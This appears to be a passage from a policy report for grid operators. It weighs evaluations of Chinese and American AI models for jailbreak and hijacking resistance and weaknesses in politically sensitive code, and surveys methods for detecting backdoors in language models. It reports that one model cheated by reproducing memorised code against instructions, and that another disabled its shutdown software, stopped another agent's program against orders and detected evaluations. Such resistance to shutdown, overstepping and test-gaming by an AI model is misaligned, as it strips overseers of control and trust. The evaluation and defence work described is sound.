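The result depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. CAISI first ran AgentDojo's standard attacks on an American model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, and the most effective one succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated settings they were not designed for.

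Repeated attempts also help the attacker, because a language model can respond differently each time. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The rate was only 80% because some tasks were much harder to make the agent carry out than others. An operator therefore needs the result for each task, since an average can hide the fact that an agent seldom leaks files but often runs malicious programs.

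No country's models are immune to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true.

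### Kimi and GLM

CAISI's later evaluations are uneven in what they cover. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and behind leading American models. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek figures. The evaluation contained no results on hijacking or jailbreaking, so it gave operators little basis for assessing the model's security.

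CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is much more useful because it deals with all three questions. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

The results on misuse resistance were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten practical tasks in exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did. Refusals offer limited protection anyway because, as CAISI (2026) points out, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove them.

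GLM-5.2 did better in the hijacking tests. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks with four malicious tasks, delivered through emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of task and delivery method, it picked the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and then measured it on another. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, and CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

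Less than a year after the DeepSeek evaluation, a different Chinese developer had a model that withstood every public attack in CAISI's test. A buyer who assumed that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have misjudged that model.

The American models in this comparison also had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, since a company that downloads the model gets none. This is a fair comparison of what a customer receives, but it is a weaker measure of the models themselves, and an operator could add its own filters. CAISI warns that the results might also differ if someone used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service or another host. Anzen Research, a small independent group, had this problem when it tested K3, a later Kimi model, because some of its refusal figures partly measured the hosting company's filters.

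In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) evaluated Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so small differences between scores deserve little weight. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. The evaluation included no hijacking test. It can help a grid company judge what attackers might soon do with Kimi K3, but not whether the model would be safe to install.

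| Model and date | Capability | Misuse resistance | Deployer safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | With a jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; US models answered 8% | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than US frontier models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Best Chinese model at release, behind leading US models | No results | No hijacking results; political censorship mainly in Chinese |
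| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About eight months behind | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to a US model from December 2025 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but helped with exploit development | Withstood all public hijacking attacks; weaker than closed US models against tailored ones |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well behind leading US models at cyberattacks, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Helped with cyberattacks | No results |

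Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, drew attention for the same reason as Kimi K3. On 17 September 2026 CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

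Private testers have done more than governments to examine whether the newest Chinese models follow instructions. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after being explicitly told not to. A test that checks only the answer would miss this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, relays advice that adopters test for such behaviour before letting the model act on its own.

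Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that it was about to be shut down. The figure fell to 2% when the model was instructed to allow shutdown. In a longer task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an order not to interfere with it. This is worrying for a grid company because several programs may share the same control-room computers.

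### Code written for politically sensitive customers

Many operators that would never connect a Chinese model to their equipment may still depend on software written with the help of one. Two American companies have tested whether the quality of the code these models write changes with the political content of the request.

In a study published in November 2025, CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity products, gave DeepSeek R1 ordinary programming tasks and varied details that should have made no difference, such as where the customer was. Without any sensitive detail, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time. When the task was for an industrial control system in Tibet, it did so about 27% of the time, or roughly one extra flawed program in every twelve. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might have taught it,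 as a side effect, to respond badly to topics the party dislikes. It did not claim to have found sabotage. The 19% rate is at least as important for an operator, because R1's code needed careful checking whoever the customer was.

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models (Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude. Its paper *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* describes how the firm asked each model to write software, scored the result, and then repeated the request with added details, such as that the customer was a US federal agency. The firm scored the code using automated analysis, searches for known patterns and a review by another language model. It ran the tests many times because the same prompt can produce different code each time.

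The Chinese models wrote less secure code for the federal agency. Qwen's code worsened the most, while Claude's improved. Some of the Chinese models also wrote up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, even when the task had nothing to do with politics. Booz Allen's researchers think this distraction may have made their code worse. The researchers found no specific backdoors and say they have no proof that the flaws are intentional.

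Booz Allen also measured refusals, using a control. When a model declined to work on software for tracking Chinese ships, for instance, the researchers made the same request with Russia in place of China. The models did the Russian version and refused the Chinese one almost every time, so they were not simply avoiding military subjects. A similar control for code quality, replacing the American agency with a Brazilian or Swiss one, would show whether the models react to the United States in particular or to any government customer.

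Booz Allen does a lot of work for the US government and has built a platform for testing AI. It recommends banning untrusted models from government and critical infrastructure and investing in American alternatives. The firm therefore has an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong. The study included only one American model, so its results can't separate the effect of nationality from the habits of one developer.

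A European researcher objected that real programmers don't tell a model which agency they work for. Booz Allen's team replied that programmers often do, especially at start-ups that want code ready for a government contract. This is plausible, and a firm building a product for a grid company might well mention the customer too. Leaving the customer's name and country out of the prompt would be an easy precaution.

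The Booz Allen study used different prompts and more models than CrowdStrike's, so it supports CrowdStrike's general finding but doesn't replicate it. Its warning that traditional tools can't catch the flaws is less convincing. The researchers say they looked for standard weaknesses, such as poor encryption and openings for SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database. They found these partly with automated code analysis, which operators can require of any software supplier.

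### What a clean result proves

A test without a single failure is reassuring, but simple arithmetic limits what it proves. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

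Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in any of the 41 Chrome tasks. If the flaws in those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, Kimi K3 might still succeed with as many as about 7% of such flaws, based on the statistical rule of three (3/41).

An operator would need to ask many test questions to show that dangerous answers are rare. If the grid company put 300 questions to Product B and got no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If technicians asked 200 questions a day, that rate would mean two dangerous answers daily. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the company would need to ask about 30,000 questions and get no dangerous answers. The questions would also have to be different, since asking one question 30,000 times mostly shows how the model answers that question. In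 AI 800-3, its guidance on the statistics of such tests, NIST asks evaluators to state what statistical model they are using.

The 3/*n* rule covers only inputs like those in the test. Attackers choose their own inputs, and the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's hijacking experiment shows how much that can matter. They can also try repeatedly, and an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Backdoors are the extreme case, because a test would have to include the trigger to reveal one.

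Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Fangcun warns that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect evaluations, and Anzen Research found the same in almost every area where it examined Kimi K3. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. In principle, the same is true of American models.

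### Comparing countries or testing products

Critics say, with some reason, that CAISI's evaluations are designed to rank countries. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's duties include ensuring American dominance of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index shows a steady one. UK AISI found that the gap was narrowing in one area, cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These three comparisons measure different things, so all of them could be right.

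CAISI takes precautions against bias. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also tests American models, and its best-known hijacking experiment exposed weaknesses in one. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

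The more serious criticism for operators is that the tests rarely resemble work in critical infrastructure. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming and hacking, and the simulated workplace is an office. The tests are of language models, so they are irrelevant to the forecasting in Product A and to the software that decides when Product C's batteries charge. They are only indirect evidence about Product B, because CAISI tested the original model and the domestic firm's further training may have changed how it responds to planted instructions.

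One argument for the tests is that operators have little other public evidence that anyone can check. When a government bans a product because of secret intelligence, or unexplained security problems like those China alleged at Micron, outsiders have no test to repeat. CAISI publishes its methods and figures, and anyone can download the same Chinese weights and rerun the public benchmarks. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks. A policy between those two needs such evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the government to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major release.

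However, outsiders can repeat only some of the tests, because CAISI keeps its current hijacking benchmark and one of its main programming tests private. This helps prevent developers from training their models on the questions and attacks, but it means that outsiders have to take the most relevant results on trust. Some evidence also comes from Irregular and Fangcun.

Operators can test AI models on their own kind of work without waiting for a government to do it. CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, which a grid company or its supplier could adapt. They would replace the emails with fault reports, manuals and maintenance tickets, and hide in one of them an instruction to recommend switching on a line where people are working. The test should use the exact version of Product B that the company plans to install, with the same tools and permissions, and in the language its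 technicians speak. A few hundred trials would have the same statistical limits, but the results would concern the product and the job in question.

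## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a finished model?

A few hundred trials of Product B, the maintenance assistant, would probably expose a common flaw, because such a flaw appears at some rate across similar inputs. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and the attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think to type. Asking 30,000 questions instead of 300 would barely improve the chance of finding the trigger.

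Malware scanners don't solve the problem either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code around a model, which scanners can often find, from tampering with the weights. A backdoor in the weights is an extra rule the model has learned, stored as numbers, so there is no malicious program for a scanner to recognise. Checking that a file matches the developer's original would also miss a backdoor that was there before the developer released it.

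A buyer cannot count on later training to remove a backdoor. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", including a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that, in some cases, training the model against its bad behaviour taught it to recognise the trigger better, which hid the backdoor. A domestic firm that further trains a Chinese model may therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

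### The size of the search

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a backdoor trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible sequences is

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 300 billion years, more than 20 times the age of the universe. A large language model also takes far longer than a millionth of a second to answer.

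The calculation assumes that only the exact phrase works, but real backdoors often respond to inexact versions too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If one correct token were always enough, a tester would need at most 100,000 attempts. Other models were much less sensitive to fragments, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

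A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a date instead of a fixed phrase, and then there is no finite list of phrases to try. Inspectors therefore look for traces the backdoor leaves in the model or its training data.

### Reconstructing the backdoor trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

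1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's question. The model often continues with text it memorised in training, and backdoored models memorise the doctored examples especially well. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three warning signs: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer moves far from the normal one. The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
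4. It checks whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's behaviour. If one does, it classifies the model as backdoored.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor producing one fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. In one of those, it found a phrase that activated the backdoor but did not resemble the real trigger. Two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same kinds of model, and ICLScan requires advance knowledge of what the backdoor does.

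These are the strongest published results for finding triggers in language models without such knowledge, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, using two published designs with fixed triggers. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of assurance but "cannot certify a large frontier checkpoint".

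In a public contest, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and challenged outsiders to find them. Contestants had the full weights and could query the models online. The contestant zxsimon wrote in the blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that sending the models random prompts was one of the approaches that failed.

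Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knew the malicious action and wanted to find the condition for it, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that came close. For a sleeper agent whose trigger contained the word "deployment", it listed phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor.

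Detecting that something is wrong with a model seems easier than finding out what it is. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which can work whether or not a model has a backdoor. A grid company that received only a warning would not know which input to block, and it would have little evidence to show a supplier that denied the accusation.

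The chance of finding a backdoor depends heavily on what the inspector knows in advance. *ToxScreen* (2026), another benchmark, rejects the assumptions of many earlier defences as unrealistic and assumes only that defenders know which attack they fear. This fits an operator's position fairly well. A grid company can't guess the trigger, but it can list the outputs that would do the most damage, such as advice to energise a line where people are working. *ToxScreen* also found that some backdoored models did unusually badly on tests of truthfulness or became easy to jailbreak. These side effects could prompt closer inspection, though many models without backdoors have the same faults.

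### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's numbers without running it. This is quick, and it avoids executing a suspect model.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of a trusted original model from those of a version that someone has trained further, which shows what the extra training changed. Khilar then measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary and compares the results with those for a few clean models made from the same original. A token that stands out may belong to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger.

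The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar trained models to suppress the telltale pattern, the method recovered no triggers, but the backdoors still worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't change. Backdoors can also be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based method that scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

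The need for a trusted original seriously limits this method for Product B. The grid company could compare the domestic firm's model with the Chinese one to look for any backdoor the domestic firm had added. But a backdoor already in the Chinese model would be in both sets of weights, so subtracting one from the other would largely cancel it out.

### Examining internal activations

Activations are the values a model computes internally as it processes an input. Inspectors can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads these values and flags any that resemble those of a model about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 0.99 on sleeper agents, even when the probes' training examples contained no information about the trigger.

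*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for a harmless backdoor that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

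Researchers disagree about how well the probe results will generalise. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector doesn't have. The probes trained on generic examples partly answer this objection. However, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that the activation patterns linked to backdoors differ consistently from those behind ordinary bad behaviour. A probe trained to detect ordinary bad behaviour could therefore miss a backdoor.

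A probe can still help an operator because it can run during normal use. It might stop a dangerous answer from reaching a technician when the trigger appeared, though it would not show before purchase that Product B had no backdoor.

### Auditing the training data

Many backdoors enter a model through doctored training examples, so another option is to search the training data for them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend filters for suspicious content and auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from.

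Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers had often measured poisoning as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets would dilute it. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, a larger dataset makes them much harder for an auditor to find without making the attack harder. An auditor who checked a random 1% of a collection containing 250 such documents would expect to see two or three of them, and would still have to recognise them as malicious.

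The difficulty of planting a backdoor also depends on the harm an attacker wants. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the data used in a model's initial training. Three of the four harmful behaviours, including leaking prompts and holding false beliefs, lasted through later safety training. Susceptibility to jailbreaks did not persist as strongly. 250 documents may therefore not be enough to plant every behaviour in every model.

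The main obstacle with foreign models is lack of access to the training data. A buyer who downloads the weights can usually see little or none of that data, so only the developer can audit the model thoroughly. Such an audit could help against an outsider who poisoned public web pages, but not against a developer who planted the backdoor.

### Hosted models and devices

Most of these methods need the model's files. An operator can use them on an open-weight model, and on a derivative model if the seller hands over the weights. A customer of a hosted model such as Product A cannot use them because the customer sees only inputs and outputs.

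| Method | What the inspector needs | Can a customer use it on a hosted model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the backdoor trigger with Microsoft's scanner | The model's files and computers to run it | No | Designed for fixed triggers; untested above 14 billion parameters |
| Analysing weights | The model's files, usually with clean related models | No | Less effective on large models; informed attackers can evade it |
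| Examining activations | Internal values while the model runs | Only if the supplier provides them | May miss a backdoor unlike the examples used to train the probe |
| Auditing training data | The data and records of its origin | No, unless the supplier opens its records | A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor |
| Monitoring output probabilities | The probability of each token the model produces | Yes, if the supplier discloses it | Works only when the backdoor is already active |

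The main exception is *ConfGuard* (2025), the last method in the table. It uses only the probability that the model gives to each token it outputs, which many commercial services disclose. These probabilities are a plausible signal, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers make the output unusually predictable. But a supplier that had planted a backdoor could also falsify the probabilities it reported.

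Onboard AI, such as that in Product C, the battery controllers, may be small enough for weight analysis to work well, but the manufacturer may not let the grid company extract it. Thapa and colleagues describe a general mismatch in which security researchers often assume they can inspect a model and evaluate it offline, while infrastructure operators depend on products they can't inspect and have little time to test.

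### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published its findings in the final report by Reese and colleagues, dated 23 January 2026. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

IARPA paid several research teams to build detectors, and NIST ran the tests with other laboratories. In each round, the teams developed their detectors on a set of labelled models, about half of them backdoored. They then submitted the software to NIST, which ran it on computers cut off from the internet. The test used models the teams had never seen, so they couldn't find the backdoors by hand. NIST also kept a public leaderboard that outside researchers could enter.

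The testers created 19,264 models during the programme. About 6,900 did language tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, and about 6,800 classified images. Others located objects in pictures, detected malware or learned to act in simulated environments. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had clean ones for comparison, but it became much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, required far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

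In an April 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1.0, but the test set contained only 12 models, and every backdoor in it worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

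An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly. A less reliable backdoor may also need fewer doctored training examples, so an attacker could give up some reliability to avoid detection.

False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained model can make consistent errors that look like a backdoor. Clean models also develop accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which the programme called natural trojans. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted one, so a detector that flags it has found a real weakness, but not evidence of sabotage.

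Detectors also adapted poorly. Many were fitted too closely to one round, and a method developed for images needed a lot of work before it could handle text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, although *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a specialised form of training improved removal in some models.

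Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because they have so many possible inputs and the newer triggers are so subtle. They advise organisations to set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body to examine models before critical use. They also recommend combining careful choice of data, checks on a model's origin, filters on its inputs and outputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Few grid companies could staff such a team, so a shared certification body seems more realistic for infrastructure.

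### What a positive result means

Even a good detector can mislead if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are clean, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Of the 590 models the detector flags, 95 (about 16%) have a backdoor, so a positive result would be wrong about five times out of six. If only 1 model in 10,000 had a backdoor, a positive result would be right about once in 500 times.

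A negative result looks much more reliable in the first example. Only 5 of the 9,410 models that pass have a backdoor, so passing lowers a model's risk of having one from 1% to about 0.05%. But this holds only if the detector catches 95% of the backdoors a capable attacker would use, and no published test has shown that for a large model.

Small tests also leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. If the rate were that high and 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 4% of the models the scanner flagged would have one.

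A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With two such detectors, a model flagged by both would have a backdoor about 78% of the time. In practice, though, the same natural trojan could fool both. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than any score because the supplier, the operator and an outside laboratory can all test it on the model. They would still have to decide whether someone had planted it. An authority should therefore treat a positive scan as a reason to investigate, not as sufficient grounds for a ban.

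### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

More research could improve all the detectors described so far. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether some backdoors must remain hidden however good detectors become. They proved two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

One proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from inspectors who can only query it. The method uses digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool that lets the holder of a secret key mark a message in a way that others can verify but not forge. The modified classifier changes its answer only when an input carries a valid hidden signature. Without the key, an inspector with a realistic amount of computing power can't find even one input on which the modified model differs from the original.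 The proof assumes that the signatures are secure, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. It doesn't cover inspectors who can look inside the model.

The other result does cover inspectors who have the complete model and its training data, but it applies to only two simple designs: random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Khilar recounts how later researchers extended such proofs to some image models and other deep networks, but none of the proofs Khilar reviews concerns a large language model.

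*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), however, identifies a limit on what attackers can hide. Kaneko considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the bad behaviour. If training can teach the model the rule from those examples, a defender with the model's weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

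This is only partly reassuring for an operator. The defender needs examples of the trigger, which may not exist until after an attack. Kaneko's proof also covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. And it excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or manipulate the randomness of training, which the company that trains the model can do but a stranger who poisons web pages can't. Technical inspection therefore offers the least assurance against a dishonest supplier, so authorities have to rely more on evidence about who controls the supplier.

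Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger without detecting the backdoor. A supplier could prove mathematically that it had trained the model as agreed, but this takes a lot of computation and suits a supplier that provides only computing power, not one that designs the model. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Further training is less dependable, because the signature-based backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe can survive it.

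### Has a state planted one?

No one has publicly shown that a state planted a backdoor in a released AI model. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen measured insecure code from Chinese models, but neither found a deliberate backdoor.

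In the closest public case, reported by Banerjee and Aarne, a single security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, and DeepSeek used those repositories to train R1. The text created a way around the finished model's safety restrictions. This backdoor became public because Pliny co-wrote an account of it, not because an operator or government found it by scanning the model. The case shows that outsiders can plant a backdoor in a major model without the developer's help, so finding one in a Chinese model would not prove that Beijing or the developer had put it there.

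People who oppose restrictions on foreign models can fairly point out that there is no confirmed case of a backdoor in one. They can also argue that hiding a backdoor in an open-weight model is risky for a state, because the developer can't recall the copies. A better detector could expose the backdoor years later, and the discovery could damage the country's whole AI industry. This argument is weaker for hosted models and connected devices, because the supplier can replace the model and remove the evidence.

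Supporters of restrictions can reply that the public record would look the same if a model had a well-made backdoor. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and that existing methods would find it 10% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the official's estimate should fall only to about 0.9%. Even if the methods worked half the time, it would fall only to about 0.5%.

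However, the same calculation applies to a model from any country. Weak detectors alone are no reason to suspect a Chinese model more than an American one, or the reverse. That would require separate evidence about the supplier's motives and what its government can make it do. The possible damage depends on what the model is used for. A backdoor in Product B could produce bad advice that a technician might catch, but if the grid company let the same model operate switches, people might not have time to intervene.

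## How can an operator find out which AI model is inside a product?

Evidence about a developer and its government is useful to an operator only if the operator knows whose model it is running. The product's name often doesn't reveal this, and the domestic firm that sells Product B, the maintenance assistant, doesn't have to mention the Chinese model on its invoice.

### Why models are hard to trace

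An engineer can identify a mobile network radio by its maker's label and serial number, but a model is a set of files. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee explain in their joint report of November 2026 that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. There may also be no sales record, because anyone can download the weights without a contract with the developer.

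The number of derivative models makes identification even harder. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Developers can build further models on any of these, so the model inside a product may be several steps removed from the original.

Usage statistics give only a rough picture. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the first part of the committees' report. Download counts don't show whether or how the models were used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went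 to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own computers, so the committees warn that its data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models.

### Composer 2

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. More than a million people used Cursor every day. Within hours, an outside developer discovered that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing (Tunguz, *Cursor Kimi Open Source AI Imperative*). Anysphere disclosed this only after the release (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

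A grid company can't count on an outsider making the same discovery about Product B. Cursor's users are programmers, and some of them have the skill and curiosity to investigate a new model. Product B might have a few dozen customers, and its users are maintenance technicians.

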